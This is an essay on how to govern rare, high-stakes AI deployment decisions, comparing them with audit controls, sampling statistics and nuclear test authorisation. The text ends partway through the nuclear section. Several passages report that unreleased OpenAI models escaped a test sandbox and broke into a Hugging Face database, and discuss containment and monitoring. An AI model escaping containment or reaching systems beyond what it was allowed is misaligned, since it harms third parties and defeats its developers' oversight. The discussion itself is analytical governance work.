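# Governing one-off, high-stakes AI deployment decisions: authority, safety cases, records and attestation

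## Deployment decisions, and what makes one non-routine

A deployment decision is a decision to make an AI system available for real use, or to limit, delay or withdraw it. The users may be the developer's own staff (internal deployment) or people outside the company (external deployment). Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make these decisions about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Organisations that buy such systems also make deployment decisions whenever they decide what a system may access.

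Most organisations govern their decisions with checks they can test across many similar cases. A bank approves thousands of loans a month, so an inspector who doubts the approvals can pull a sample. Some AI deployment decisions are too rare to sample. A developer releases its first model at a new level of danger only once, and restarts a training run after a serious failure at most a few times. Governing such decisions requires other means.

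### From training to release

A frontier model starts as a large set of numbers, its weights, which the developer adjusts by training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In later rounds, many of which use reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. During research, OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that restrict what it can reach. OpenAI now conducts frontier training with no live internet access. During internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. External deployment makes it available to people and organisations more broadly. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

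OpenAI's protections change as a model moves from research to internal use. During training, OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring because it cannot yet count on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. Containment has to loosen once staff start working with the model. They can then give it access to more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring. The move to internal use is therefore a large step, even though customers don't see it.

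It can also hurt outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models without their usual guardrails had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into a database belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools and content. The public had never had access to those versions. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared such an event to a new aircraft crashing onto bystanders during a test flight.

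Deploying a model involves many decisions besides the launch. Somebody has to decide whether a training run may start or continue, whether staff may use the model, which systems it may reach when they do, who outside the company gets it and in what form, and later whether to update, restrict or withdraw it. Release can take several forms, including gradual release, gated access and access hosted by the developer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists these and observes that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about external releases. Some of the researchers it cites suspect that companies largely lack governance for internal deployment. According to OpenAI's partial account of its own process, the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of leaders, "may" review its determinations.

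Developers have written some of their rules into safety frameworks, published policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and approvals. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

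OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* sets thresholds at two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the Critical level, it must do this while the model is still in development, whether or not it plans a release. Safeguards are measures that lower the chance or scale of harm, such as monitoring, refusal of dangerous requests or limits on who may use the model. The risk that remains after safeguards is the residual risk, which someone must accept or refuse. The developer then describes its tests, the risks it found and its safeguards in a system card, a public report that accompanies the model. Ziosi and colleagues describe the use of such documents as uneven.

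### What auditors call unusual

Management writers have long distinguished routine decisions from non-routine ones. A footnote in a Pearson management book traces the distinction to Herbert Simon's *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960) and Peter Drucker's *The Effective Executive* (1967). An OpenStax textbook calls the two kinds programmed and nonprogrammed. People make programmed decisions repeatedly, using rules they can teach a newcomer. Nonprogrammed decisions are novel and unstructured, with poorly defined criteria. This description is fair, but it is a weak test of whether a particular decision is routine, because an executive can call almost any decision novel or familiar as it suits them.

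Financial auditors needed something firmer, because an unusual deal is a good place to hide fraud. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies in the United States. Its standard on fraud, *AS 2401*, defines significant unusual transactions as significant transactions that are "outside the normal course of business" or that otherwise appear unusual because of their timing, size or nature. A deal of a familiar type can therefore qualify if it is far larger than any before it, and a small deal can qualify if the company has never done one of that kind.

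For fiscal years that began before 15 December 2014, PCAOB's wording referred to transactions that appeared unusual given the auditor's understanding of the company. PCAOB's *Related Parties* (2014), which adopted the present text, replaced that test with one based on the transaction's timing, size and nature. Someone still has to notice that a transaction looks unusual, but the newer definition directs attention to its features rather than to how familiar it feels. Familiarity can mislead AI developers too. Staff who have worked with dozens of intermediate versions of a model may find the final one ordinary, even though its abilities are new to everyone it will affect.

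An earlier text of ISA 315, the international auditing standard on identifying risks, also separates non-routine transactions from judgmental matters, such as accounting estimates with large measurement uncertainty. In this text, which Chartered Accountants Ireland reproduces, non-routine transactions are unusual in size or nature "and therefore occur infrequently". They are riskier, according to the text, because management intervenes more in how to account for them, people collect and process more of the data by hand, the calculations or principles may be complex, and a company may struggle to build effective controls over them. The 2019 revision still singles out controls over entries for non-recurring, unusual transactions, as a passage in SAICA's *ISA 315 Revised 2019 Event Questions and answers* shows.

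In the PCAOB's example of this weakness, monthly sales pass through a company's ordinary controls, but the entries for a merger or a one-time asset write-down might not get the same level of control. Auditors therefore look into the purpose and approval of the individual transaction.

The auditing definition fits AI poorly in two ways. It relies on a company's "normal course of business", but a developer whose every major model outstrips the last has only a short period of normal business to compare with. It also omits whether a company can undo the transaction, and the ability to reverse a decision is a large part of an AI system's safety. In auditing, quick reversal is, if anything, suspicious. PCAOB's examples of transactions that may lack substance include one that a company enters shortly before the end of a reporting period and unwinds shortly after.

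### Four tests

A decision is non-routine when it recurs too rarely, or differs too much from earlier ones, for past performance to show whether the people who made it decided well. Four tests help to classify a decision as routine or non-routine.

Recurrence is the number of times the organisation has made a decision of this kind and then learned how it turned out. Ten releases in a year are therefore a thin record if eight of them are too recent for their harms to have surfaced.

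Judging whether a decision resembles earlier ones takes more care. Earlier cases are evidence only if they match the present one in the factors that harm depends on: what the model can do, what it can access, who uses it and which safeguards surround it. All of these may have changed even if the meeting, the checklist and the signatures look the same.

The test of judgement is how far a rule settles the answer, so that two competent people would reach the same one. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in civil aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A manufacturer can argue about whether its aircraft meets that figure, but does not choose it. The phrase "sufficiently minimise" in OpenAI's framework gives no such figure.

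Reversibility covers both the decision and its effects. A developer can switch off a model hosted on its own servers but cannot recall copies of published weights. Even a hosted model may already have done something that switching it off won't undo, such as leaking a company's data. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, lists criteria for choosing which risks to track, including that a risk be "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". These are close to the tests of resemblance and reversibility.

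The four do not carry equal weight. A decision that fails on recurrence or resemblance is non-routine, because no usable record exists. Heavy reliance on judgement does not by itself make a decision non-routine. Courts use judgement in sentencing every day, and observers can study the results. Such reliance does make a record less informative, since good results may have depended on luck or on a person who has since left. Irreversibility rules out the usual remedy for ignorance, which is to try something and correct it. A company that tries an unfamiliar meeting-notes tool on one team, with nothing confidential, makes a non-routine decision that hardly needs governing. The hard decisions combine a missing record with wide judgement and irreversible effects.

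A decision is an emergency when time is short, which is separate from whether it is non-routine. Some emergencies are routine, and organisations drill for them. For example, OpenAI has built a control that stops further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to IT之家, and a company can rehearse that kind of response. Conversely, a developer may deliberate for months over a release unlike any before it.

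A non-routine decision also differs from an exception, in which a rule covers the case and someone sets the rule aside. Exceptions can become routine, as when a firm waives the same test every month, which is bad practice. The PCAOB describes management override as overriding controls that otherwise appear to work, whereas an unusual transaction can have every approval that company policy requires. Many non-routine deployment decisions break no rule because no rule covers them.

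A decision's importance also does not determine whether it is routine. Hundreds of lives depend on each departure of a full airliner, but airlines have dispatched so many flights that they can predict a great deal about the next one from the record.

### Five hard cases

A small update to a released model, such as one that makes it better with spreadsheets, is routine. Such updates recur, resemble earlier ones and pass or fail largely by rule, and a developer that hosts the model can restore the old version. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It built automated evaluations to keep up with that pace, and continued expert-led "deep dives" to check that the evaluations measured the right things. Those checks matter because treating an update as routine depends on the tests being sensitive to whatever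 it changed.

The first model at a new threshold is at the other end. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity in its upcoming model Astra (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes, defines Critical capabilities as those that bring a real risk of a new route to severe harm "with no ready precedent", so the lack of earlier cases is part of the definition. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to define at least one risk tier that their model has not yet reached, so if progress continues, each of them will one day have a model that crosses a tier for the first time.

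OpenAI said that with Astra it was following the approach it had adopted in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology. That procedural precedent shows that the company knows how to convene the reviewers and tighten access, but it offers little evidence on whether safeguards will hold against a model that can attack well-defended computer systems on its own. The procedure was also changing. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, in The Free Press Journal, reported the same month that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds first outlined in it. When a company revises a rule while the first case under it is pending, much of the decision depends on judgement.

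Resuming a paused training run is not strictly a deployment decision, because nobody gains access to a model, but it should be treated as one because a model can do harm from inside a training environment. Whether the decision is routine depends on why the developer paused the run. The earlier weeks of training are good evidence about the next ones if the cause was a power failure. If a model escaped its sandbox, those weeks are evidence about safeguards that failed, and the repaired safeguards have no track record yet. In August 2026 OpenAI kept many workloads related to Astra and to cybersecurity on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. A written standard of that kind leaves less to judgement if it addresses the cause of the pause, though somebody still has to judge whether it does.

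A developer can also delay work when nothing has failed. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Because there is no repair to inspect before work starts, the decision at the end of the six weeks depends on whether the developer has learned anything in that time that should change its plans.

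Withholding a model is a non-routine decision when the model reaches a new level of capability, even though it seems safe and a company may hardly treat it as a decision. OpenAI, for example, says that it has held back GPT‑6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Holding back is usually easy to reverse, so it needs less assurance. One reason to treat it as non-routine anyway is that the company never sees the harm that a release would have done. It therefore cannot learn from the outcome whether its caution was justified, and even a hundred such decisions would provide little evidence. Another reason is that refusing an external release leaves open what staff may do with the model. If they go on using it with access to internal systems, the company is still deploying it internally, and the Hugging Face break-in shows how much internal use can matter.

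In the remaining case, a manufacturer of, say, train brakes buys a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software by itself, and an engineering manager proposes giving it access to the code that controls the brakes. For the vendor, this is one more customer. The manufacturer's purchasing department has bought hundreds of software licences, and its programmers may have used the same agent on the company website for a year without trouble, but a mistake in the brake code could do far more harm. The developer's system card is of limited help because the developer tested the agent in its own settings, not on this code with these tools. The decision is also harder to reverse than it looks, because the manager can revoke the agent's access in a minute, but a faulty change may by then be running in trains. The same deployment can thus be routine for the vendor and non-routine for the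 buyer, who has to accept the residual risk.

### Small updates that add up

The easiest of these cases, the small update, causes the most trouble over time. Suppose a developer treats an update as small if it raises the model's score on a test of hacking ability by less than three percentage points over the previous version. If twelve monthly updates each add two points, a model that solved 40 per cent of the tasks at the start of the year solves 64 per cent at the end. Every update satisfied the rule, and nobody decided to offer the public a model that solves 64 per cent. In general, a rule that permits a rise of up to *d* per update permits a rise of up to *n* × *d* over *n* updates, so it sets no limit on the total.

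The drift can happen without any change in the model's abilities. One team connects the model to a web browser, another lets it work for hours without a person checking, a sales team opens it to a new group of customers, and a fourth loosens a filter that blocked too many harmless requests. Even if each change is modest and each team reviews its own, nobody may have assessed the resulting system as a whole by the end of the year.

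Under the European Code, developers should leave a safety margin below the point at which risk becomes unacceptable, partly to allow for gains in capability after the assessment. Small updates use up that margin. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often include no such margin. Without one, the first few updates may already raise a model's risk above the level its reviewers accepted.

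Auditors face a similar problem with unusual transactions. The PCAOB has them consider whether a transaction belongs to a larger series of linked arrangements that lack substance "individually or in the aggregate", so they may assess the series as a whole even where each step would pass on its own. A developer can do the same by comparing each update with the last version that received a full review, and requiring another full review once the total change in abilities, access, users and safeguards passes a set limit. The developer has to do this while the series is still running, whereas an auditor often examines a period that has closed.

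A fixed limit on capability would serve the same purpose across the industry. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman have proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass such a limit, InfoCom reported on 1 December 2026. Many small steps can get around a rule about the size of each step, but not a fixed limit. However, the limit only detects improvements that its measure captures. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, in combination with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Advances in reasoning allowed OpenAI to improve its models without major new training runs, so the other evaluations would have to detect much of the drift that small updates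 cause.

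## Why controls tested by repetition say little about a single judgement

A control is a check that an organisation builds into its work to prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that a second person must approve every payment over $10,000. Customers, investors and regulators deciding whether to trust an organisation usually receive evidence that an independent firm looked at a number of cases and found that the checks took place. Companies now offer this kind of evidence about their AI systems too. It works well for recurring controls, which operate in the same way many times, but it is much weaker than it looks for a one-off decision such as releasing the first model at a new level of danger.

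### How auditors test a control

A control has design effectiveness if it would prevent or detect the errors that matter when competent people with the right authority carry it out as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if people do carry it out that way. The payment rule is well designed if the approver sees both the invoice and the order, and it operates effectively if approvers compare the two month after month.

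The PCAOB's *AS 2201* is the American standard for auditing a listed company's internal control over financial reporting. Under it, auditors can usually judge whether a control is well designed through a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from its origin to the accounts, ask staff what they do at each step and read the documents that staff use. To judge whether the control works in practice, they may also re-perform it by doing the check again themselves. The PCAOB ranks re-performance as the strongest evidence and asking staff as the weakest, which is not enough by itself. Testing a control more extensively and over a longer period gives auditors more evidence.

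Auditors rarely test every occurrence of a control. Doing so would be impractical, according to *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* from the FRC, Britain's audit regulator. For the payment rule, auditors might pick sixty payments at random and check each for a second approval. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on audit sampling, they first set a tolerable rate, the highest rate of missed approvals that would leave their reliance on the control unchanged. They might choose 5 per cent or less if they want to rely heavily on the sample, or accept 10 per cent or more if they have other tests to fall back on.

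A new control is hard to test because it has no past cases to examine. If a company replaces a control during the year, the PCAOB lets auditors ignore the old one only once the new one has run for long enough to test. A 2004 standard, which the SEC published and the PCAOB has since replaced, required auditors to modify their opinion if a company had repaired a weak control shortly before the year's end and they thought the repaired control had run too briefly. A company with a monthly control can wait until it has run enough times, but waiting does not help an AI developer that uses a control once a year, on a different model each time.

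### What the common frameworks certify

Most American companies organise their controls using the framework from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, which is sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations. The *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, last revised in 2013, groups seventeen principles under five components: the control environment (values, oversight and responsibility), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. A company's managers assess its controls against a recognised framework, often COSO's, and the auditor uses the same one. COSO does not certify anyone.

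The opinion the auditor then signs is narrow. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) explains that internal control over financial reporting is only one element of internal control. Its purpose is to make the accounts reliable. A clean opinion means the auditor has reasonable assurance that, on a given date, the company had no material weakness, which is a gap in its controls that could plausibly let through a serious misstatement. The opinion does not cover whether the transactions were wise, and a company can account perfectly for a disastrous merger.

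COSO issued guidance on AI that generates text, images or code on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies its 17 internal control principles to eight types of use, such as extracting data, reconciling accounts and summarising documents. Most of these are office tasks that recur constantly, and the recommended controls suit them. For example, an agent that matches accounting entries posts a match by itself only when its confidence is above a tested level. Several people must approve any change to that level, and the agent's work is then sampled to confirm that it is still accurate.

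For larger decisions, COSO also recommends a committee drawn from several departments to approve high-impact uses, "what if" exercises to find hidden dependencies, and a fresh risk assessment before a significant change affects operations. These steps should improve a decision, but the committee still has to judge whether a particular approval is right.

Business customers of a cloud or AI company often ask for the vendor's SOC 2 Type II report. An accounting firm examines the vendor's controls over security and, if the vendor chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers how they operated over a period, commonly six to twelve months. According to the audit firm Linford & Co, auditors judge operating effectiveness by sampling. The report can show that the vendor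 promptly removed departing staff's access in every case sampled. Its criteria don't cover whether the vendor's latest model would help someone attack a power grid.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. Independent bodies certify organisations against it. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not whether any model is safe, and the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues count it among the standards that mainly address narrow AI (systems built for limited tasks) and largely predate general-purpose models.

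The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also from 2023, is voluntary guidance under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and does not lead to a certificate. As Ziosi and colleagues summarise part of it, NIST wants organisations to specify why they are developing a system, what features and requirements it has, who has a stake in it and which settings will matter. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, which is the hardest part of deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

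### The argument and its premises

The case against relying on such evidence for a novel decision has three premises:

1. Assurance that a control works comes from seeing it work in many similar cases.
2. A novel decision is a single case, unlike the earlier ones in ways that matter.
3. Evidence that people followed a procedure does not show that their judgement was right.

If all three hold, neither a long record of orderly approvals nor a complete checklist for this decision gives much assurance that the decision is right.

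Not every control has to be tested on many cases. The PCAOB generally expects automated controls to carry less risk than manual ones if the company's general IT controls work. For some controls, a walkthrough may be enough evidence of operation if the risk is low enough. Auditors can accept so few cases because they know the mechanism. Software that blocked an unapproved payment yesterday will block one tomorrow unless somebody changes it. Repeated testing therefore makes up for not knowing exactly how a control produces its result.

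Parts of a deployment decision benefit from this exception. Engineers can inspect a switch that cuts a model off from the internet, test it a few times and predict what it will do. Nobody can predict as reliably how a panel of executives will weigh ambiguous test results when a launch is already late. The exception also fails where a generative AI model does the checking, because its output is probabilistic and can be confidently wrong, as COSO warns. The premise still holds in the weaker form that assurance comes from many similar cases or from understanding a control well enough to predict it.

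A sample of past decisions does not include the next one. The PCAOB requires that every item in the population have a chance of selection, and a decision that nobody has made yet has none. Inferring anything about that decision from earlier ones means assuming that nothing relevant has changed. Auditors are wary of that assumption even over short periods. If they test a control in September and give an opinion as of December, the PCAOB requires them to consider what more evidence they need for the remaining months, depending partly on whether the controls may have changed. An AI developer can replace a model, its safeguards and half the members of the panel between major releases.

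Auditing rules also distinguish following a procedure from getting the right result. A payment without the required approval may still be proper, so the PCAOB expects misstatements to be rarer than missed approvals. A company can also have a material weakness in its controls while its accounts are correct. For payments, following the procedure still helps ensure the right result, because an approver who compares the invoice with the order will usually notice a wrong amount. It helps less when the procedure does less to determine the answer. A panel can receive every report, hold every meeting and still reach a bad decision, because the procedure specifies what to read but not how much risk to accept.

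### Working the numbers

Suppose a control fails in a fixed share *p* of cases, independently each time. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which this chance is still 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 59 cases and no failure, the result is just under 5 per cent, so auditors can say with 95 per cent confidence that the control fails less than one time in twenty. The table shows the results for fewer cases. Its last column gives the chance that a poor decision-making panel, one that is wrong a fifth of the time, would have the same perfect record.

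| Cases without a failure | Failure rate below which 95% confidence is possible | Chance of this record if one decision in five is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | 45% | 33% |
| 20 | 14% | 1% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.0002% |

The tables that auditors use agree with the formula. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, from an audit guide of the American accountants' institute, puts the limit at 2.4 per cent for 125 cases without a failure and at 1.5 per cent for 200. A single failure among the 125 raises it to 3.8 per cent. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development is slightly more cautious and arrives at 64 cases, rounded up to 65, where the formula gives 59.

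If an auditor checks 59 randomly chosen loan decisions and finds no errors, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 5 per cent. A bank can find 59 loans in a morning. A developer that makes five major releases a year would need almost twelve years to reach 59 release decisions, and by then the early releases would be weak evidence about the latest. A company can tolerate errors in 5 per cent of its payments because it can correct them, but that rate would be too high for decisions that could cause a catastrophe. Showing with the same confidence that a panel errs less than once in a thousand decisions would take 2,995 decisions without an error.

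The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. That is reasonable for a missing signature, but a bad release decision may go unnoticed because nobody happened to misuse the model. Suppose that only one bad decision in ten leads to visible harm. A panel that was wrong every time would still have a 59 per cent chance of making five releases without an incident. After 59 releases without an incident, an observer could conclude only that fewer than about half of the decisions had been wrong. Trouble-free releases are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of properly approved payments.

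A statistician who works with prior probabilities might fairly object that people don't start from complete ignorance. If she begins by treating every failure rate between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely, one good decision lowers her 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate from 95 to 78 per cent, and five good decisions lower it to 39 per cent. These limits are a little better than the figures in the table. If she is confident about a panel after watching it make one decision, most of that confidence will usually have come from what she already knew, such as how the safeguards work or how the model performed in tests. Such knowledge can be excellent evidence, but it comes from outside the control's record.

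### How a control can fail despite a clean record

Executives who own a control can override it, and the PCAOB warns that they can do so unpredictably. A random sample is a poor way to find overrides because they are rare, yet they tend to be the cases that matter. Suppose a chief executive forces through two of a year's 200 approvals against the reviewers' advice. Auditors who draw 60 at random have a 49 per cent chance of missing both. Even if those two approvals did all the damage, the true failure rate is 1 per cent, well below the tolerable rate of 5 per cent.

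For this reason, the PCAOB does not let auditors rely on controls alone to deal with override. Auditors must also select particular accounting entries and examine their support, even where the controls over such entries work. Warning signs include entries by people who do not normally make them, and entries made at the end of a period with little or no explanation. A reviewer of deployment decisions could look for similar signs, such as an approval given without reasons, the day before an announced launch, by an executive who is not usually involved.

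Override is harder to see in a deployment decision than in the accounts, because an executive need not break any rule. The executive might bring the launch forward, so that reviewers have two days for work that needs two weeks, or reword a criterion that the model was about to fail. The PCAOB observes that senior managers at small companies are more involved in performing controls, which makes checks on override more important, and that these companies might rely on closer oversight by the audit committee. Even a very large AI company has the same problem when its chief executive and a few colleagues decide on a release. They operate the control and are also the people most able to override it, so someone else has to guard against override, for example a person with a veto.

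Controls can also fail when people act in good faith. In a review control, a person checks other people's work for errors. For example, a finance director might compare each department's monthly spending with its budget and investigate every difference above 2 per cent. A review control's precision is the size of the error it would reliably catch, which is easy to state in this example because the threshold is fixed. The PCAOB allows one control to compensate for a weakness in another only if the compensating control is precise enough to prevent or detect a material misstatement.

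A panel that reviews a model before release also performs a review control, but hardly anyone could state its precision. They could not say, for example, whether the panel would notice that a safeguard works in English but fails in Hindi, or that the testers gave up on a dangerous task after two hours when a determined attacker would spend two weeks. Minutes recording that six senior people met for ninety minutes and approved the release show that the control operated, but not what it could detect. It would help if a second panel re-performed the review using the same file, without knowing the first panel's decision. If the two panels disagreed, that would show that the outcome depends on who sits on the panel. Agreement would be less informative, because both panels might have missed the same thing.

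A control can also work perfectly and still miss dangers that are not on its list. The PCAOB points out that auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded purchases, they have to look elsewhere, for example at later payments. Similarly, a developer that checks a model against each risk in its framework will not find a risk that nobody had thought of when the framework was written, however carefully it checks. A control also cannot catch what never passes through it, so even a flawless control at the point of public release would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in by unreleased models.

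In one of COSO's case examples, an accounting team used generative AI to estimate expenses from the pattern of past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system missed the change and failed to record a monthly expense. The team found the omission in its month-end analysis, adjusted the following month's accounts and introduced alerts for changes in billing patterns. The mistake was easy to correct because another check took place within weeks. A developer that releases a model whose weights anyone can copy may have no later chance to correct a mistake.

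Finally, people mistake evidence of compliance for evidence of safety. A developer may truthfully report that it completed all of its required evaluations, that each has an owner and that every owner signed on time. This shows diligence, but the model may still have passed because the tests were too easy, and a dashboard on which every item is green would not show that. The train brake manufacturer from the earlier example could make the same mistake if its AI vendor sends a SOC 2 report and an ISO certificate. Both may be genuine and useful, for instance as evidence of how the vendor protects the manufacturer's source code, but neither shows whether the agent writes safe brake software.

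Compliance evidence is attractive partly because it is easy to produce and check. For AI systems, COSO suggests replacing a single pass or fail with tolerances for several qualities, such as accuracy, data leakage, bias and security. Measuring these qualities comes closer to evidence of safety than counting signatures does. Someone must still decide which qualities to measure and where to set the tolerances, and that judgement is hardest when a system is new.

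### What repetition can still contribute

Recurring controls still have some use for non-routine decisions, because much of the process around each new decision repeats. Someone has to finish the tests before the meeting, test the version that the company will release, send reviewers the full results, not just a summary, record objections, and confirm that the conditions of approval are in place before access opens. An auditor can sample all of these steps. Including small updates, a developer might produce 59 cases in a year or two.

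This still supports the claim that decision-makers had the right material and followed their own rules. That claim is modest but important, because a panel that saw results for the wrong version can be right only by luck. The PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not operating effectively than to conclude that it is. Skipping a required test on a single major release is therefore a serious warning, even though completing every required test on a single release proves little.

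However, the small updates have to be comparable to the major release. When auditors divide items into groups to reduce the sample size, the PCAOB has them group relatively similar items together. Reviewers who always receive full results for a minor update may not receive them for a flagship model that the sales department has already announced. Pooling the two kinds of release would hide this difference in pressure.

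Drills add more useful cases because they can test judgement as well as procedure. COSO recommends separate evaluations, such as simulated adversarial exercises, independent challenge sessions and tests on hypothetical data, which can uncover problems that continuous monitoring misses. For a release panel, an outsider could prepare fictional files, some sound and some with a hidden flaw. One file might contain results from an earlier version of the model, and another might describe a safeguard that nobody had tested against a patient attacker. Without the sound files, a panel that rejected everything would get a perfect score. If the panel caught the flaws in all 20 of 20 flawed files, the formula above would put its rate of missed flaws below 14 per cent.

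That result would give the panel's review a measured precision that it otherwise lacks, but only for flaws like the planted ones. The person who writes the files can include only dangers that somebody has imagined, and a panel that knows it is in a drill may read more carefully than it would in the week of a launch. Drills therefore support the claim that the panel can recognise known kinds of flaw, but give much less support to the claim that it would recognise a new one.

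Past decisions are another source of cases. Auditors compare the previous year's accounting estimates with what then happened, to see whether management leans in one direction. The PCAOB specifies that this comparison is not meant to question judgements the auditor reasonably made on the information available at the time. The distinction is just as useful for AI, because a reviewer who looks only at outcomes will penalise sound release decisions that happened to turn out badly and reward reckless ones that happened to turn out well.

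The comparison works best if the developer writes down forecasts. A release involves one decision but perhaps forty predictions, such as how long skilled attackers will need to get round a filter, how many dangerous requests per million will slip through, and how many false alarms the monitoring will raise. Suppose outcomes are worse than forecast in 30 of the 40. If the forecasts were independent and equally likely to err in either direction, this would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. The true probability is higher, because forecasts about one model are not fully independent and a single wrong assumption can affect many of them. Still, such a record can reveal a habit of optimism after one or two releases, long before anyone could judge the panel by its decisions. It cannot help with decisions to withhold a model, because most of those forecasts are never tested.

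### Examining the single decision

The strongest reply is that auditors do not rely on repetition either when a case is important enough. When they plan a sample, the PCAOB has them set aside any items for which they should accept no sampling risk, such as those large enough to cause an intolerable misstatement on their own. They examine every one of these items. They also examine each significant unusual transaction (as defined earlier) that they identify, whether or not the controls around it work.

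The current rules centre on the transaction's business purpose, or lack of one. Under the PCAOB's requirements, auditors read the underlying documents, compare them with what management and others have told them, and check that the company authorised the transaction under its own policies. They evaluate whether its form is needlessly complicated and whether it helps the company to reach a financial target. They must also evaluate whether the company has properly accounted for and disclosed it. A reviewer could put similar questions to a deployment decision:

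| What auditors examine in an unusual transaction | Possible counterpart in a deployment decision |
|---|---|
| Agreement between the documents and management's explanation | Agreement between the full test results and the summary the panel read |
| Authorisation under company policy | Approval by the right people, before access opened |
| Ability of the other parties to meet their obligations | Ability of customers and partners to run the safeguards assigned to them |
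| Unwritten side agreements | Promises to a customer of wider access or an earlier date |
| Help in reaching a financial target | A launch date that suits a funding round or answers a rival's product |
| Discussion with the audit committee or board | Discussion with the board or its safety committee |

Suppose a developer says it is releasing a model to a few hospitals first to learn about its risks. A reviewer who reads the contracts may find that the hospitals have agreed to report nothing back. The developer's explanation then fails, regardless of its record on earlier releases or how complete its checklist is. The reviewer can discover this by examining this one release, and sampling any number of others would not have revealed it.

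A reviewer can therefore still gain assurance about an individual decision by examining it directly. Direct examination also guards against override better than sampling does, because the reviewer examines the decision that an executive had most reason to force through. It has limits even in auditing. The PCAOB acknowledges that auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained to do so, and that people who collude can give auditors persuasive but false evidence. In an AI company, much of the evidence comes from tests that the developer designed, ran and summarised, so a reviewer may need to rerun some of them.

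Auditors examining a merger check whether it was genuine, authorised and properly reported, and they have accounting rules for judging the reporting. They do not certify that the merger was a good idea. A reviewer of a deployment decision can likewise find out whether its stated purpose is the real one, whether the right people approved it and whether the documents support what the panel was told. But whether the model is safe enough to release depends on how the system and its users will behave in future. To assess that, the reviewer needs a stated standard of safety and an argument connecting the test results to it.

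## How nuclear plants and spaceflight authorise one-off operations

Auditors mostly examine an unusual transaction after the company has made it. A nuclear plant or space agency must examine an unusual operation beforehand, because a failed test or launch can kill people within minutes. Both therefore use special authorisation, a separate and more demanding procedure for rare or unfamiliar operations. Investigators have documented how such procedures failed, or why nobody started them, and an AI developer can learn at least as much from those cases as from the rules.

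### Infrequent tests at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants take extra precautions before "infrequently performed tests or evolutions". An evolution is a planned operation that changes the state of the plant, such as starting up or shutting down the reactor. Lochbaum (2016) explains why in *Problems with “Infrequently Performed Tests” at Nuclear Plants*, a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists. Workers stay proficient through habit at tasks they do every week, but if they last did a task many months ago, they may have forgotten a step, or the procedure may have changed since.

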